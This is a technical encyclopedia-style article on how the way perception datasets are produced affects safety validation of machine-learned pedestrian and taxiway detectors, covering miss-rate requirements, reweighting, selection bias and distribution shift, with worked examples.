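# Data-generation process analysis in the safety validation of machine-learning perception models

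## Perception models and what safety validation asks of them

Data-generation process analysis is the study of how a dataset came to exist. In the safety validation of machine-learning perception models, it connects a result on recorded data with a claim about what will happen in use. A perception model is a machine-learned component that estimates the state of the surroundings from sensor data, for example by turning a camera image, lidar scan or radar return into "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". The data-generation process (statisticians also write "data-generating process") is everything that determines which data exist and what they contain: the scenes that occurred, the sensors that recorded them, the choice of recordings to keep, the labelling, and the split into training and test data.

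Engineers cannot test a perception model on every street where it will be used, so they specify in advance the conditions in which the system has to work, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below 70 km/h. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). A safety case is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and for a perception model, almost all the evidence supporting that argument is data.

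### A pedestrian detector and its data

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the camera-based pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system. The system's code and images are also published, so outsiders can check every number. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

The system's radar tracks objects ahead. When the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) drops below four seconds, software passes the latest camera image to the detector, a neural network with about 7.5 million adjustable parameters. The detector draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian and attaches a confidence score. A second network then compares the image with the training data and rejects unfamiliar input, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. If the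 detection passes this filter and a few plausibility rules, the car brakes at full force.

A perception model can be wrong about whether an object exists, its state, or its class. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) gives an example of each: the model fails to detect a road user, underestimates its speed, or classifies a pedestrian as a cyclist. For emergency braking, missing a pedestrian matters most. The miss rate is the share of real objects that the model fails to detect.

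To build a pedestrian detector, developers supply images in which each pedestrian is labeled, and a training algorithm adjusts the detector's parameters until its output comes close to the labels. These examples take the place of the written functional specification that an ordinary component would have (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025), so any case missing from the examples is also missing from the specification.

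Developers divide the labelled images into sets for different uses. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions and settings. Borg and colleagues, for example, used 27,843 validation images to choose the confidence score, 0.448, above which a box counts as a detection. Developers keep the test set out of development because a model can fit the images it learned from and still fail on others. SMIRK has two test sets, one for the developers and a final one for a separate company that had no part in building the model. No human figure appears in more than one stage. Of the simulator's eight figures, three were used for development, two for the developers' own test, and three (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) for the final test.

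In safety engineering, "validation" also means, more broadly, establishing that a component is fit for its purpose, whereas verification establishes that it meets its requirements. The National Academies describe verification as checking whether the system is built correctly and validation as checking whether the right system was built. Verifying the pedestrian detector means checking whether its miss rate stays under the agreed limit on agreed images, while validating it means checking whether meeting that limit will keep the car from hitting people on the roads where it drives. A detector can pass verification and fail validation because someone set the wrong limit or because the images did not represent those roads.

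### From a crash to a limit on misses

Borg and colleagues started with a hazard analysis, which identified two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for no reason. Unnecessary braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. They used these hazards to derive requirements for the detector, including a miss rate of at most 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres when the time to collision is under four seconds.

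The restriction to a region follows from physics. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds. If it can decelerate at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 27 metres to stop, plus about 10 metres for half a second of system delay and, say, 3 metres of margin, which makes 40 metres in all. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this sum of braking distance, delay and margin among the standard ways to decide whether an object is critical. The car can therefore avoid a collision if it detects a pedestrian at 78 metres, but at 30 metres it can only make the collision less severe. In 25 simulated scenarios, SMIRK braked at the first possible image every time and still hit two pedestrians, so a better detector would not have prevented those collisions. One of the pedestrians had started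 20 metres away and run towards a car moving at 16 metres per second.

The 7% figure has a weaker basis, because Borg and colleagues took it from earlier research and did not calculate it from a tolerable crash rate. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) had noticed the same gap in safety cases generally. The argument for the vehicle is about crashes, the argument for the component is about detection rates, and nothing connects the two. Their method, applied here to the pedestrian detector, works as follows.

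1. Set an upper limit on the probability that errors by this component cause a crash.
2. From the vehicle's hazard analysis, take each scenario in which a wrong move ends in a crash. Here, a person stands in the lane and the car will hit them unless it brakes.
3. Work out by physics and simulation which sequences of perception errors would produce the wrong move. One missed image is harmless; a long run of them is not.
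4. Split the scenario by conditions that affect perception but leave the car's dynamics alone, such as darkness or crowding, and estimate how often each occurs.
5. Translate the limit on sequences into a limit on single images, because single images are what a test set can measure.

The risk from each scenario is how often it occurs, times the probability of the dangerous error sequence within it, times the probability that this sequence ends in a crash. The sum of these risks, plus an allowance for unlisted scenarios, has to stay under the limit from step 1.

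Salay and colleagues studied a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Their analysis showed that losing braking for 0.48 seconds at the worst moment, or about five frames at ten frames per second, causes a crash. The tracking software drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in the approach. They then measured how often the detector missed the car ahead, separately for ordinary scenes and for crowded ones (more than ten objects within 40 metres).

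| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in one approach | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

Crowded scenes make up only about 4% of driving and had the lower measured miss rate, yet they contribute almost 90% of the final risk bound because the test data included only 67 crowded frames, with three misses. Using the measured rate of 4.5% in the formula gives a chance of 14 misses of about one in ten million, while using the upper bound of 11.0% gives about one in 500. With one approach every 500 metres, as the case assumes, the combined bound is about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. No manufacturer could accept that rate, but the bound is this high mostly because so few crowded frames were tested. Additional test frames from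 crowded scenes would lower it without any change to the detector, provided the miss rate stayed near 4.5%.

Step 5 has a more serious weakness, because its formula treats misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. In the pedestrian example, the camera takes about 19 images between 78 metres and 40 metres, and a single detection is enough to brake in time. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 7% of pedestrians per image would miss a pedestrian in all 19 images about once in 10^22 approaches. If it instead misses the same 7% of pedestrians in every image and never misses the rest, this would happen in 7 of every 100 approaches. A detector could meet the 7% limit in either case. SMIRK's filter makes misses dependent by design, since an object it has rejected once stays rejected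 in all later images.

Borg and colleagues limit runs of misses by requiring that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian at most once. In their results, they apply a looser limit that allows 3% of sequences to fail. In the final test with the filter on, 2.3% of sequences failed, which is within the looser limit but above the 1% that the requirement allows.

### The parts of a test, and what a benchmark score leaves out

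A perception test consists of scenes, reference labels, and a metric with a pass mark. Hoss and colleagues take these three parts from a general taxonomy of testing. The reference labels, often called ground truth, are the answers against which the tester scores the model's output. In SMIRK, the scenes are scripted, the simulator generates the labels, and the metrics include the miss rate. With real recordings, people usually draw the labels, and they make mistakes.

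The metric needs a rule for when a box matches a label. The common rule sets a minimum for intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. SMIRK's minimum is 0.5. Borg and colleagues show a box around a real pedestrian that reaches only 0.4 because it is too large. The box counts as a false alarm, though braking for the pedestrian would have been right.

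Public benchmarks such as KITTI and nuScenes, two collections of recorded street scenes, fix all three parts, and the pass mark is usually outranking earlier algorithms. The usual score is average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the model reports, so recall and miss rate add up to one. Raising the confidence threshold step by step trades recall for precision, and average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Because it does not depend on a particular vehicle or task, it is useful for comparing detectors.

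A metric that counts every missed object equally does not measure safety. At 50 km/h, a car reaches a child 15 metres ahead in about one second. An adult at 150 metres is almost eleven seconds away, which gives the detector another hundred camera images in which to find them. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a real KITTI scene in which a detector has 100% precision and 56% recall but misses a cyclist at risk of a fatal collision. The paper's proposed safety score for that scene is zero. Hoss and colleagues also report that the nuScenes ranking of detectors would look significantly different if it were based on how errors affect the car's planned path.

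Several proposals account for how dangerous a missed detection is. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) computes recall separately for objects at imminent risk of collision. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, give each pedestrian a criticality score between 0 and 1. Two thirds of the score comes from the earliest time at which the car and pedestrian could meet, and one third from the distance between them. They added distance because the time measure alone had rated people right beside a slow car as uncritical, which shows that such weights can also be wrong. Salay's method depends less on judgment, because it counts a miss only if the hazard analysis has placed it in a dangerous sequence. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) has since applied that template to a camera detector, counting only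 misses inside a marked region of the image as hazardous.

### What an evaluation has to deliver

Before deployment, an evaluation has to give error rates for each relevant condition, because an average can conceal a complete failure. Training encourages such failures because it minimises the average error, and so, as the National Academies point out, tends to give up accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Crash records show the result in whole cars. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars with pedestrian emergency braking, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Newer cars do better. Night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025 in tests by the motoring association AAA, according to AASHTO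 Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, though high-visibility clothing sometimes led to a complete loss of detection.

SMIRK's published counts contain a failure of this kind. In the final test, the filter raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18% to 3.2% of images. That is well within the 7% limit, and average precision at that range fell only from 0.995 to 0.988. But 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the male figure, and the only man in that test set is the construction worker. Every figure went through the same scenarios, so roughly 30,700 of the close-range images show him. The system missed him in about 8% of them, which exceeds the limit. The developers had trained the filter on three figures, none of them in work clothes.

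Each error rate also needs a statistical uncertainty. Without one, the result from the 67 crowded frames would have looked reassuring. The model's confidence scores should also be checked for calibration, which means that they match observed frequencies. For example, nine in ten of the boxes scored 0.9 should contain a pedestrian. With calibrated scores, a car can respond sensibly when a detection is uncertain, for instance by slowing down until the camera has a better view. The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data must match the conditions of use as closely as possible.

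Finally, the evaluation has to state the conditions under which its results apply. SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Even within those conditions, the final error rates were measured on only three animated figures, and how far they apply to other pedestrians depends on how the images were produced.

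## Why a test result depends on how the data were produced

The argument for analysing the data-generation process before trusting a test result has four premises:

1. A safety claim concerns errors in use. For a pedestrian detector, that means errors on the people the car will actually meet.
2. A test measures errors on a sample, such as a folder of labelled images.
3. The result on the sample supports the claim about use only if the tester knows how the sample relates to use.
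4. The sample alone cannot reveal that relation.

So the tester has to examine how the data were produced, as well as the sample itself, before the result can count as evidence of safety. The first two premises are hardly disputed, the third follows from arithmetic, and the fourth rests on a proof.

### The mix of conditions

A detector's overall miss rate is an average over conditions. Let z stand for a condition, p(z) for the share of all pedestrians whom the car meets in that condition, and r(z) for the miss rate among them. The overall miss rate R is then

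R = Σ p(z) r(z)

where the sum runs over all conditions. This holds for any detector and any list of conditions, as long as each pedestrian falls under exactly one of them. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Miss rate | Share of pedestrians in the test | Share of pedestrians in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 95% | 70% |
| Night | 8% | 5% | 30% |
| Overall miss rate | | 1.35% | 3.1% |

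The detector is the same in both columns and every measurement is correct, yet the miss rate in use is 2.3 times the rate in the test. Reweighting corrects for this by keeping the two measured miss rates and replacing the test shares with the shares in use. These must be shares of pedestrians, not hours, because a car that spends 30% of its time in the dark may meet only 10% of its pedestrians then, in which case its overall miss rate would be 1.7%.

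Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) at the car supplier Bosch warned in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that a test result carries over to use only if the training data, the test data and the data encountered in use are independent samples from one distribution. Deliberately adding rare, dangerous scenes to the test set might therefore distort the estimate. Reweighting also solves this problem, provided that the testers recorded which scenes they added and know how often such scenes occur in use.

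### When reweighting fails

Reweighting changes each condition's share of the data but not its miss rate, so it assumes that the miss rate measured for each condition in the test also holds in use. Suppose the testers recorded their night images on lit city streets, but the cars will drive at night on unlit country roads. If the detector misses 25% of pedestrians on unlit roads, the true overall miss rate is 8.2%. Reweighting still gives 3.1%, because both kinds of road are labelled "night".

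Splitting "night" into "lit" and "unlit" shows that the test set contains no pedestrians on unlit roads. The miss rate there is unknown, and no choice of weights can supply it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states two requirements for this kind of reweighting. Every kind of input that occurs in use must also occur in the test data, and a given input must have the same probability of each label in both. The country roads violate the first requirement. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that without such overlap, even the usual definition of a change in the relation between inputs and labels fails. The paper proposes a replacement that still yields a bound on the error, but estimating it requires data from the country roads, which these testers do not have.

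### Two test sets with the same score

Test and use can also differ when the roads, light and weather all match. Suppose two companies each test the same new detector on 1,000 pedestrians, and it misses 20 of them, or 2%, in both tests. The first company's cars recorded everything, and its staff labelled every pedestrian. To save storage, the second company's cars kept a scene only when an older onboard detector fired, so its test set lacks any pedestrian the older detector missed.

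For the first company, 2% is a fair estimate of the miss rate in use, but for the second it covers only the pedestrians the older detector found. If the older detector missed 10% of all pedestrians, the new detector's true miss rate is 0.9 × 2% plus 0.1 times its miss rate among those the older one missed. The total is 1.8% if the new detector would find all of them, 6.8% if it would miss half, and 11.8% if it would miss them all. The higher figures are quite possible, since a person in dark clothes behind a parked van is hard for any camera-based detector to find.

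Nobody could discover this by inspecting the second company's folder. The images are sharp and the labels are correct, but neither shows the older detector's 10% miss rate. Recording another 100,000 images in the same way would make the 2% estimate more precise but no more accurate.

Under standard assumptions, selected data show the true relation between inputs and outcome if and only if outcome and selection are independent once the inputs are known. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this in 2014, and *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022), a neuroscience paper, restates it. For the detector, the condition requires that among pedestrians in the same conditions, the saved ones be no easier to detect than the others. A recorder that saves a scene every ten minutes meets this condition, but one that saves a scene only when an older detector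 finds a pedestrian does not. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to add outside data that did not pass through the selection. The second company could also have saved a few scenes at random moments, had people label them, and counted how many pedestrians the older detector missed.

In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that companies often collect training data as a side effect of ordinary business, disconnected from the setting where the system will be used.

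### What the sample cannot reveal

Cars in use produce many unlabelled images, but Garg and colleagues prove that a tester cannot, in general, work out the error rate in use by comparing these images with the test set. This holds even if the tester knows the full labelled test distribution and how often each input occurs in use. Without further assumptions about the classifier, the tester can determine the error rate only if assumptions about what changed between testing and use are strong enough to fix how labels relate to inputs in use.

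A small invented example shows why. A detector looks at image patches and reports a pedestrian whenever it finds an upright shape. The test set has 1,000 patches. Of the 200 that show pedestrians, 180 contain an upright shape, and so do 80 of the 800 others (posts, for instance). The detector is wrong about 20 pedestrians and 80 other patches, which makes an error rate of 10%. In use, upright shapes turn up in 50% of patches instead of 26%. Here are three possible reasons, with the errors per 1,000 patches:

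| What changed in use | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pedestrians, who look the same as before | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| More upright shapes, each as likely as before to be a pedestrian | 14 | 154 | 17% |
| More posts, and as many pedestrians as before | 20 | 320 | 34% |

All three explanations fit every labelled test image and every unlabelled image from the road. The first is called label shift and the second covariate shift. Garg and colleagues show that a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one of these shifts gets it wrong under the other. To choose between the explanations, the tester has to find out whether the new streets have more people or more posts.

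Two sets of street images may differ even if the streets themselves do not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares datasets from different periods and warns that the differences between them may come from changes in collection or processing as well as from changes in the population. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that infinitely many transformations could turn one dataset into another, and that identifying the right one requires either assumptions about what stayed constant or knowledge of the causes.

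In practice, estimates from unlabelled images are often good. Garg and colleagues' method uses the labelled test data to choose a threshold for the detector's confidence scores, such that the share of test images scoring below it equals the measured error rate. The estimated error rate in use is then the share of unlabelled images from use that score below the same threshold. On image and text collections with noise, re-collected images or new subgroups, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. In the example with the posts, however, it would return the same number for all three rows, because their inputs are the same. A tester who relies on such a method therefore needs a reason, based on how the data arose, to believe that the method can handle the change.

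### Bright and dark taxiways

A single factor, such as image brightness, can greatly affect a test result. TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft along the taxiway, uses a camera picture to estimate the plane's heading and distance from the centreline. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network's heading estimate was correct for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones.

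They then worked out what this meant for the plane. For each true position, they counted how often the network reported each possible position, separately for bright and dark images. They combined these frequencies with a model of the steering and computed the probability that the plane strays too far from the centreline within 40 time steps. These are the worst cases for a plane that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

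| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

An earlier analysis pooled the bright and dark images. The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and little more than half the figure for a dark one. It weights the two conditions by their numbers of images in the dataset, which may not match the mix of bright and dark conditions in any airport's schedule.

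Pooling also distorts the sequence of errors. The pooled model samples the lighting anew at every time step, but a dark taxiway stays dark, so the same error can recur step after step. A controller that keeps receiving the same wrong heading will keep steering the plane off the line. With the plane centred and straight in the dark, the network classified it as turned to one side 621 times and as straight 499 times. In bright light, the counts were 44 and 964.

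Watson and colleagues found the problem because they thought to separate the images by lighting. Their method relies on an expert to name the conditions, so if wet tarmac had a similar effect, it would still go undetected in both halves of the data.

### Three causes of distribution shift

The most thorough official treatment of these problems is a 2025 National Academies report, written by a committee led by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania. It covers machine learning in physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, as of the end of 2024. The best image classifier it cites is correct on 97% of images in a standard benchmark, but a safety-critical system commonly has to keep its error rate to one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is per image and the second is for failures of a whole system, usually per hour of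 operation. Still, the gap is so wide that the committee sees no way to close it with existing machine-learning methods alone. It wants other safeguards around the model, such as radar and lidar for when the camera fails.

The National Academies define distribution shift as a mismatch between the training data and the data met after deployment, and give three causes:

- **Gaps in the data.** The system enters a part of its ODD that the data cover poorly. A network that learned from clear pictures of stop signs, for example, has trouble with signs in harsh weather.
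- **Simulation.** Developers often simulate scenes that are rare or dangerous to record, and simulated images differ from real ones.
- **A changed mix.** Because training favours common cases, errors increase when rare ones become more frequent. This happens when a medical imaging system that learned from a university hospital's patients moves to a hospital for veterans.

The third cause changes the shares p(z) in the formula, as in the example of day and night. The first two affect the miss rates r(z), which the test has either not measured, as on the unlit roads, or measured on something else. Reweighting can correct only the third cause. The detector-triggered recordings come closest to the first cause, although a list of road and weather conditions would show no gap in them.

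The committee concludes in Finding 3-8 that current machine-learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. It calls for components with a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain, not just on average. Developers would divide that domain into scenarios and collect enough data to reach a target accuracy in each.

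Such a requirement would make part of the data-generation analysis unnecessary, because the overall miss rate can never exceed the highest rate in any single condition. If the developers in the example brought the night-time rate down to 1%, the overall rate would be 1% for any mix of day and night, and they would not need to know how often the car drives in the dark. They would still need a complete list of conditions, though, and would have to know whether their night images came from lit or unlit roads. The committee also warns that a model built to withstand every change in the mix may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

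### Is enough real driving a substitute?

If a company tests its cars on the roads where they will operate, the test conditions match the conditions of use, and there seems to be nothing left to analyse. Robotaxis now supply this kind of evidence. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's robotaxis covered about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives Waymo's own figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles.

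The objection is largely right for the same cars in the same cities. Such a record is better evidence than any set of images, and its readers can skip most questions about scenes and sensors.

The 68% figure still depends on where the cars drove. It is an average over cities, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. If Waymo moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, the average reduction would probably fall without any change to the cars. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the low figure for San Francisco may only reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) had to allow for the same uncertainty in the data for both driverless and human-driven cars before comparing their crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS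 figures, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it examined.

Crash records also describe the whole car, so they provide little information about a single camera model that might go into another vehicle. They accumulate only after deployment, so they can't help decide whether the first car may drive without a human.

### Do large pretrained models generalise anyway?

Foundation models are very large models that developers train on vast, varied datasets and then adapt to a task. The training data may include unlit country roads in every season, so the narrowness of one company's recordings might not matter. For that to be true, the miss rate would have to be the same in every condition. The shares would then drop out of the formula, and any test set with correct labels would give the right overall miss rate.

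A test can understate a detector's miss rate in use even if the detector misses less on average than an earlier one. Suppose a pretrained detector cuts all misses by four fifths, to 0.2% by day and 1.6% at night. The test with few night images now gives a miss rate of 0.27%, while the true rate in use is 0.62%. Both are far lower than before, but the test still understates the true rate by a factor of 2.3. Showing that the miss rate is even across conditions requires testing the model in each condition, on data of known origin.

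The National Academies point out that large pretrained models and their training data are now so large that it is virtually impossible to trace an output back to its causes. For the same reason, a tester may be unable to find out whether the test scenes, or others from the same streets, were in the training data. The National Academies committee judged that foundation models fell short of safety standards at the end of 2024. The models have improved a great deal in the two years since, but testers need to know where the test data came from however good the model is.

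### Can formal verification do without test data?

Perception models have to be verified by testing because mathematical proofs are not sufficient for them. A proof can cover every input of a given kind rather than a sample, and for small networks there are proofs that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the output. The National Academies explain why such proofs are not enough for perception. The methods work only on networks orders of magnitude smaller than current perception models, and a change in the weather is not a small change to the pixels. It is also unclear how anyone would write "there is a car in this image" as a mathematical condition.

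Researchers can prove properties of the rest of the system by replacing the perception model with an assumption about its errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which set out a range of estimates that the model may give. The system is safe if the model keeps to its contract, which the researchers check using recorded data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise derives error bounds from data, then gives a proof about the known parts of the system.

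Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, make explicit how a test result depends on the data. From recorded runs in one environment, they count how often the perception model gives each estimate in each true state and put a confidence interval around each frequency. A program then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour across all frequencies within those intervals. The resulting guarantee is that, with a stated confidence in the data, the system behaves safely with at least a stated probability.

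That guarantee means little in a new environment until someone collects data there. Peper and colleagues use the new data to compute, for each state, the probability that the model's error frequencies still lie within the old intervals. They recommend summarizing these probabilities by their median over all states, because the minimum is too sensitive to states with few data. Like any average used in safety work, the median can hide failures, since it can stay high while the old intervals no longer hold in almost half of the states.

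The objection holds for the controller and the vehicle's motion, where a proof can replace a great deal of testing. For the perception model, the result of a proof still depends on what the data contain. The taxiway figures, for example, also come from formal verification. The calculations were equally rigorous for both sets of images, but they gave 0.307 for the pooled images and 0.551 for the dark ones.

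### Can anyone describe the process fully?

The last objection accepts that a test result means nothing until someone has analysed how the data were produced, but adds that nobody can do this completely, so no test result means anything. The objection is right that the analysis cannot be complete. Willers and colleagues explain that the relevant distribution is one of pixel values, which people can analyse only through factors they can name, such as daylight or weather, and any list of these may have gaps. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that achieving a representative dataset is at the very least uncertain and in some cases impossible. Its working group considered requiring only the test set to be representative, but could not agree even on that.

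Developers can start collecting data before the analysis is finished. The National Academies describe a cycle in which developers collect a first set of data, study how it varies, and then decide what else to record. But developers must do enough analysis to interpret a result before anyone relies on it.

That analysis only has to cover the factors that change the miss rate or influence which scenes end up in the data, and even partial knowledge of these factors limits the range of possible miss rates. The second company in the thought experiment could not learn its true miss rate, but once it knew that the older detector missed 10% of pedestrians, it could place the rate between 1.8% and 11.8%. A tester can put a bound on the effect of unlisted conditions in the same way. If those conditions account for at most 0.5% of pedestrians, even a detector that misses every one of those people has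 an overall miss rate of at most 3.6% instead of 3.1%.

How much this helps depends on the strength of the claim. An allowance of half a percentage point is tolerable when the limit is 7%, as it was for SMIRK. When the limit is one error in a billion, the objection holds, because the tester would have to show that unlisted conditions are about that rare, which no description of the process can establish.

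## Tracing the data from scene to label

A pedestrian who crosses the road in front of a test car enters the dataset only if the camera takes a usable picture, the recorder saves it, an engineer keeps it and an annotator draws a box around the person. Each of these steps fails more often in some conditions than in others, and the finished dataset rarely shows where a step failed.

### From the street to the image

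The people a car can encounter depend on where and when it drives. A fleet whose drivers work office hours passes many schoolchildren and few people walking home from a bar. The log normally contains the route and the time but nothing about the streets the fleet never took, so developers need outside data, such as pedestrian counts by hour, to find out which people the cars did not encounter.

Each encounter then has its own details, such as the person's clothes, posture and distance, the parked cars in between, the rain and the street lamps. Maps, weather services and lidar can supply some of these. Hardly anyone records how dark a coat was, and a person who stays hidden behind a van leaves no data.

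Light from the scene passes through the windscreen and the lens, either of which may be dirty, and falls on the sensor. In poor light, a camera can open its aperture, expose for longer or amplify the signal. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) explains that these adjustments cause, respectively, a shallow zone of sharp focus, motion blur and noise. Car cameras usually have a fixed aperture, so they can adjust only exposure time and amplification. When the car turns, the blur in pixels is roughly the focal length in pixels times the turning speed in radians per second times the exposure time in seconds. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a turn of 20 degrees (0.35 radians) per second, a 2-millisecond exposure blurs the image by less than a pixel, while a 30-millisecond exposure blurs it by about ten pixels, close to the 12 or 13 pixels that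 a pedestrian 40 metres away spans in width.

Publishers of image datasets typically remove the exposure time and amplification values, for privacy or to save memory, although these take up only a few bytes per frame. Sensors also age, so new images of the same streets can differ from older ones, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*.

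A processor in the camera then corrects the colours, removes noise and compresses the file. Noise removal can erase the faint outline of a distant person in dark clothes. The log should contain the camera's software version, since an update may alter every later image. The raw sensor readings are usually discarded because a two-megapixel camera at 30 frames per second and 12 bits per pixel produces over 300 gigabytes an hour.

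### From the recorder to the label

Most fleets cannot keep all their video, even compressed, so the recorder saves only some scenes, according to a rule. It may save a scene every ten minutes, the seconds before hard braking, or any scene in which an onboard detector fires, as the second company's cars did in the earlier thought experiment. The log usually shows which rule triggered a recording but not how many scenes were skipped. A simple counter for each combination of hour, road type and light level would preserve that number.

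Engineers then curate the recordings by deleting duplicates and defective files and sometimes adding rare scenes. A script that deletes blurred images also removes many images of pedestrians at night. Drenkow and colleagues note that public image datasets often exclude challenging conditions. To measure the effect of the deletions later, engineers need the script and a list of the deleted files with their times and camera settings.

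Annotators follow written rules that specify whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian and how small a figure can be and still be labeled. A good log records the version of the rules, who drew each box, and how often annotators disagreed. Most datasets store only the final box, so the disagreements are lost, and a person every annotator missed looks like part of the background.

### The dataset as a conditional distribution

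One formula covers all of these stages. Let z stand for the facts about the scene, including who is really there, s for the state of the camera, such as its exposure time and software version, x for the image, and y for the label. Let k be 1 if the record ends up in the dataset and 0 if it does not. Then

p(z, s, x, y, k = 1) = p(z) · p(s | z) · p(x | z, s) · p(y | x, z) · P(k = 1 | z, s, x, y)

From left to right, the terms describe the world, the camera's response to it, the picture, the annotator's answer and the selection. The label depends on z as well as x because annotators may use information beyond the picture, such as a lidar scan or a later frame. For a scene the recorder skipped, y is the label an annotator would have given.

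A dataset contains only records with k = 1. Dividing by the overall probability of being kept gives the distribution that the dataset follows:

p(z, s, x, y | k = 1) = p(z, s, x, y) · P(k = 1 | z, s, x, y) / P(k = 1)

If every record has the same chance of being kept, the last two terms cancel, and the dataset follows the same distribution as everything the cars met. Otherwise, selection distorts the distribution. In the earlier example, 30% of the pedestrians the cars met in use appeared at night, but only 5% of those in the test did. This happens if a pedestrian at night is about one eighth as likely to be kept as one by day, since 0.3 × 1/8 and 0.7 × 1 are in a ratio of about 5 to 95.

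A tester can get these chances from the recorder's counters and then reweight the data by counting each night-time pedestrian eight times. Reweighting fails where the chance was zero, as with the unlit roads, and it does not correct the annotators' errors.

In the formula, p(z) describes the scenes, and the two camera terms describe how scenes become pixels. Abrecht and colleagues note that different sensors can therefore record scenes from the same p(z) and still produce different data.

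### Finding the factors

No list of what belongs in z can be complete, but a systematic search can make the gaps smaller.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats perception as a form of measurement. Engineers who measure a length list everything that could have distorted the reading and estimate its uncertainty, rather than claim to know the true value. For a pedestrian detector, the score on a test set is only one input to that estimate.

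To find the other inputs, Czarnecki and Salay draw a "perception triangle". Its corners are a concept ("pedestrian"), the real situations to which the concept applies, and the sensor data. Sensors turn the situation into data, and the detector has to get from the data back to the concept. They draw the triangle once for development, where people label the data, and once for operation, where the trained model interprets it alone. This yields seven sources of uncertainty:

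| Source | Example for the pedestrian detector | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Does someone on a kick scooter count? | Expert review, disagreement between annotators |
| Coverage of scenes in development | Hardly any wheelchair users | Extra labels for scene properties, field data |
| Situation | A half-hidden person at dusk | Distance, occlusion, light and clutter, and their effect in tests |
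| Sensor | Noise, poor calibration | Sensitivity studies |
| Labelling | An overlooked person | Several annotators per image |
| Model | Unclear what the network has learned | Confidence measures |
| Operation | A misaligned camera, an unfamiliar scene | How often novel inputs occur |

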